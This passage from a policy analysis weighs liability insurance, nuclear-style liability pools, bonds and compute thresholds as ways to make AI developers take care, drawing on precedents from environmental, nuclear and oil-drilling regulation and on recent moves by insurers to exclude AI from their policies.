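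Insurance priced by risk has also worked for fuel tanks at petrol stations. The Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents* credits it with preventing more than 3,000 leaks in Michigan over eight years, at an average clean-up cost of $125,000 each. Oil wells and fuel tanks suit this kind of insurance because they are numerous and fail often enough for insurers to learn which owners are careless. AI agents that make small, frequent mistakes may come to resemble them, but a model that causes one catastrophe would not.

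### Harm too large for one company

Big companies can be judgment-proof too. Akey and Appel list Superfund claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the EPA recovered only a fraction of the money. Asbestos litigation has bankrupted at least 85 firms, according to Gormley and Matsa, who cite projections of $200–265 billion in total costs to defendants.

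For nuclear power, Congress dealt with this problem by pooling liability and capping it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what the owner of a plant would owe after an accident, which helped persuade private companies to invest, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. (The NRC is the federal nuclear regulator.) Each owner buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the covered reactors must contribute, wherever it happened. The Congressional Research Service (2025) gives the amounts:

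| Source of money | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance at the plant | | $0.5 billion |
| Contributions from all reactors | 95 × $158 million | $15.0 billion |
| Possible 5% surcharge | 95 × $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
| Cap on the industry's liability | | About $16.3 billion |

Victims are much better off with the pool than with a claim against a single bankrupt company. But each owner has a weaker incentive to prevent accidents, because an owner at fault pays the same amount per reactor as every other owner, about 1% of the shared money. Other owners do gain a reason to care about its safety. The pool is also capped, so victims or taxpayers would bear about $84 billion of the losses from a $100 billion accident.

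The act is a precedent for paying for catastrophes, but it isn't evidence that liability prevents them, because the NRC also licenses and inspects every reactor. Nobody can separate the effect of that oversight from the effect of the pool.

A similar pool for AI would have far fewer members. To match the nuclear owners' $15.8 billion, twelve frontier developers would each have to contribute about $1.3 billion, which the largest could probably afford. To cover a $1 trillion catastrophe, they would each have to contribute $83 billion. The law would also have to define a frontier developer, whereas a nuclear reactor is easy to recognise.

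### Early evidence from AI

Insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued exclusion forms for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which covers any model that is trained on data and can create content or responses. The definition has no size test, so it applies equally to a frontier model and a small company's chatbot.

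S&P Global reports that large insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, have asked regulators for permission to limit what they pay on AI claims. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of such requests. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that by July more insurers were applying to use Verisk's AI exclusion forms.

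The 80% refers to requests, though, not policies. Most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI in September (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*), which leaves customers and insurers to argue over each claim. The head of the insurance broker Marsh said that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A few new companies see an opportunity, including Testudo, which wants to start insuring AI risks early.

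These filings and approvals are documented, but their effect on safety has to be inferred. Exclusions could well make developers less careful. In the hospital accident described earlier, a $50,000 precaution would have removed a 2% chance of a $5 million injury. Suppose the developer has $1 million in assets and a $10 million policy. If the policy covers AI, an insurer that priced the risk accurately would cut the premium by about $100,000 in return for the precaution, so the developer would take it. If the policy excludes AI, the developer can lose only its own $1 million. Its expected loss is then $20,000, which is less than the $50,000 price of the precaution, so it does better to skip the precaution.

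Exclusions would also complicate the compulsory insurance that Gabriel Weil proposes, because a requirement to buy insurance becomes a ban if nobody sells it. A similar problem arose with pollution. Federal laws required companies that handled hazardous chemicals to prove they could pay for damage, but Katzman writes in *Environmental Risk Management through Insurance* that the market for pollution insurance had collapsed by the end of 1984.

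Some developers have changed their products after being sued. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, a year after Megan Garcia sued the company over her son's death. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, about a month after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued the company over his suicide. The timing suggests the lawsuits mattered, but both companies were also facing bad publicity and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission. In both cases a family could connect a death to a particular product, which victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic may be unable to do.

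### Two kinds of arbitrage

A developer can avoid liability by changing which company owns the risk and how much money that company has, whereas avoiding a threshold involves changing the model, the way the developer counts compute or the name of a release.

| | Avoiding a threshold | Avoiding liability |
|---|---|---|
| Typical method | Train a smaller model by distillation, or leave some compute out of the count | Move the work to a subsidiary or a small contractor, or pay out cash to shareholders |
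| Who is most tempted | Developers planning a model just above the line | Rich companies with assets to protect |
| Effect on care | Avoids the required tests and reports | Leaves the new owner less reason to prevent accidents |
| Records that would reveal it | Training logs and cloud bills | Ownership records, accounts and insurance policies |
| Main remedy | Count every stage of training, and let regulators designate models below the line | Make parent companies pay, or require a bond or insurance |

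Avoiding liability looks worse for safety than avoiding a compute threshold in one respect. A laboratory that trims a model to 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP to stay under a threshold still has all its assets at stake if the model hurts someone. If it moves the same model to a subsidiary with $50 million, it has less to lose from an accident, and Akey and Appel's study of factories shows that companies in that position tend to take less care. But moving the model won't avoid a compute threshold, because it doesn't change how many operations were used to train it.

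Some companies can escape both size thresholds and liability without planning to. A start-up with $3 million in the bank that distils a capable model using 10^24 FLOP is below every threshold in force for the most powerful models, and it has almost nothing for a court to take. Texas drillers also had little to take before 2002, and the bond requirement changed their behaviour because they had to post a bond before they could renew their licences. The best evidence for liability is therefore partly evidence for regulation in advance.

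A bond would be harder to impose on AI developers. Texas could require one from every producer because drilling already needs a licence, and it based the amount on the number of wells. Anyone with enough chips can train a model without a licence. Requiring a bond only from large developers would again exempt the start-up with $3 million.
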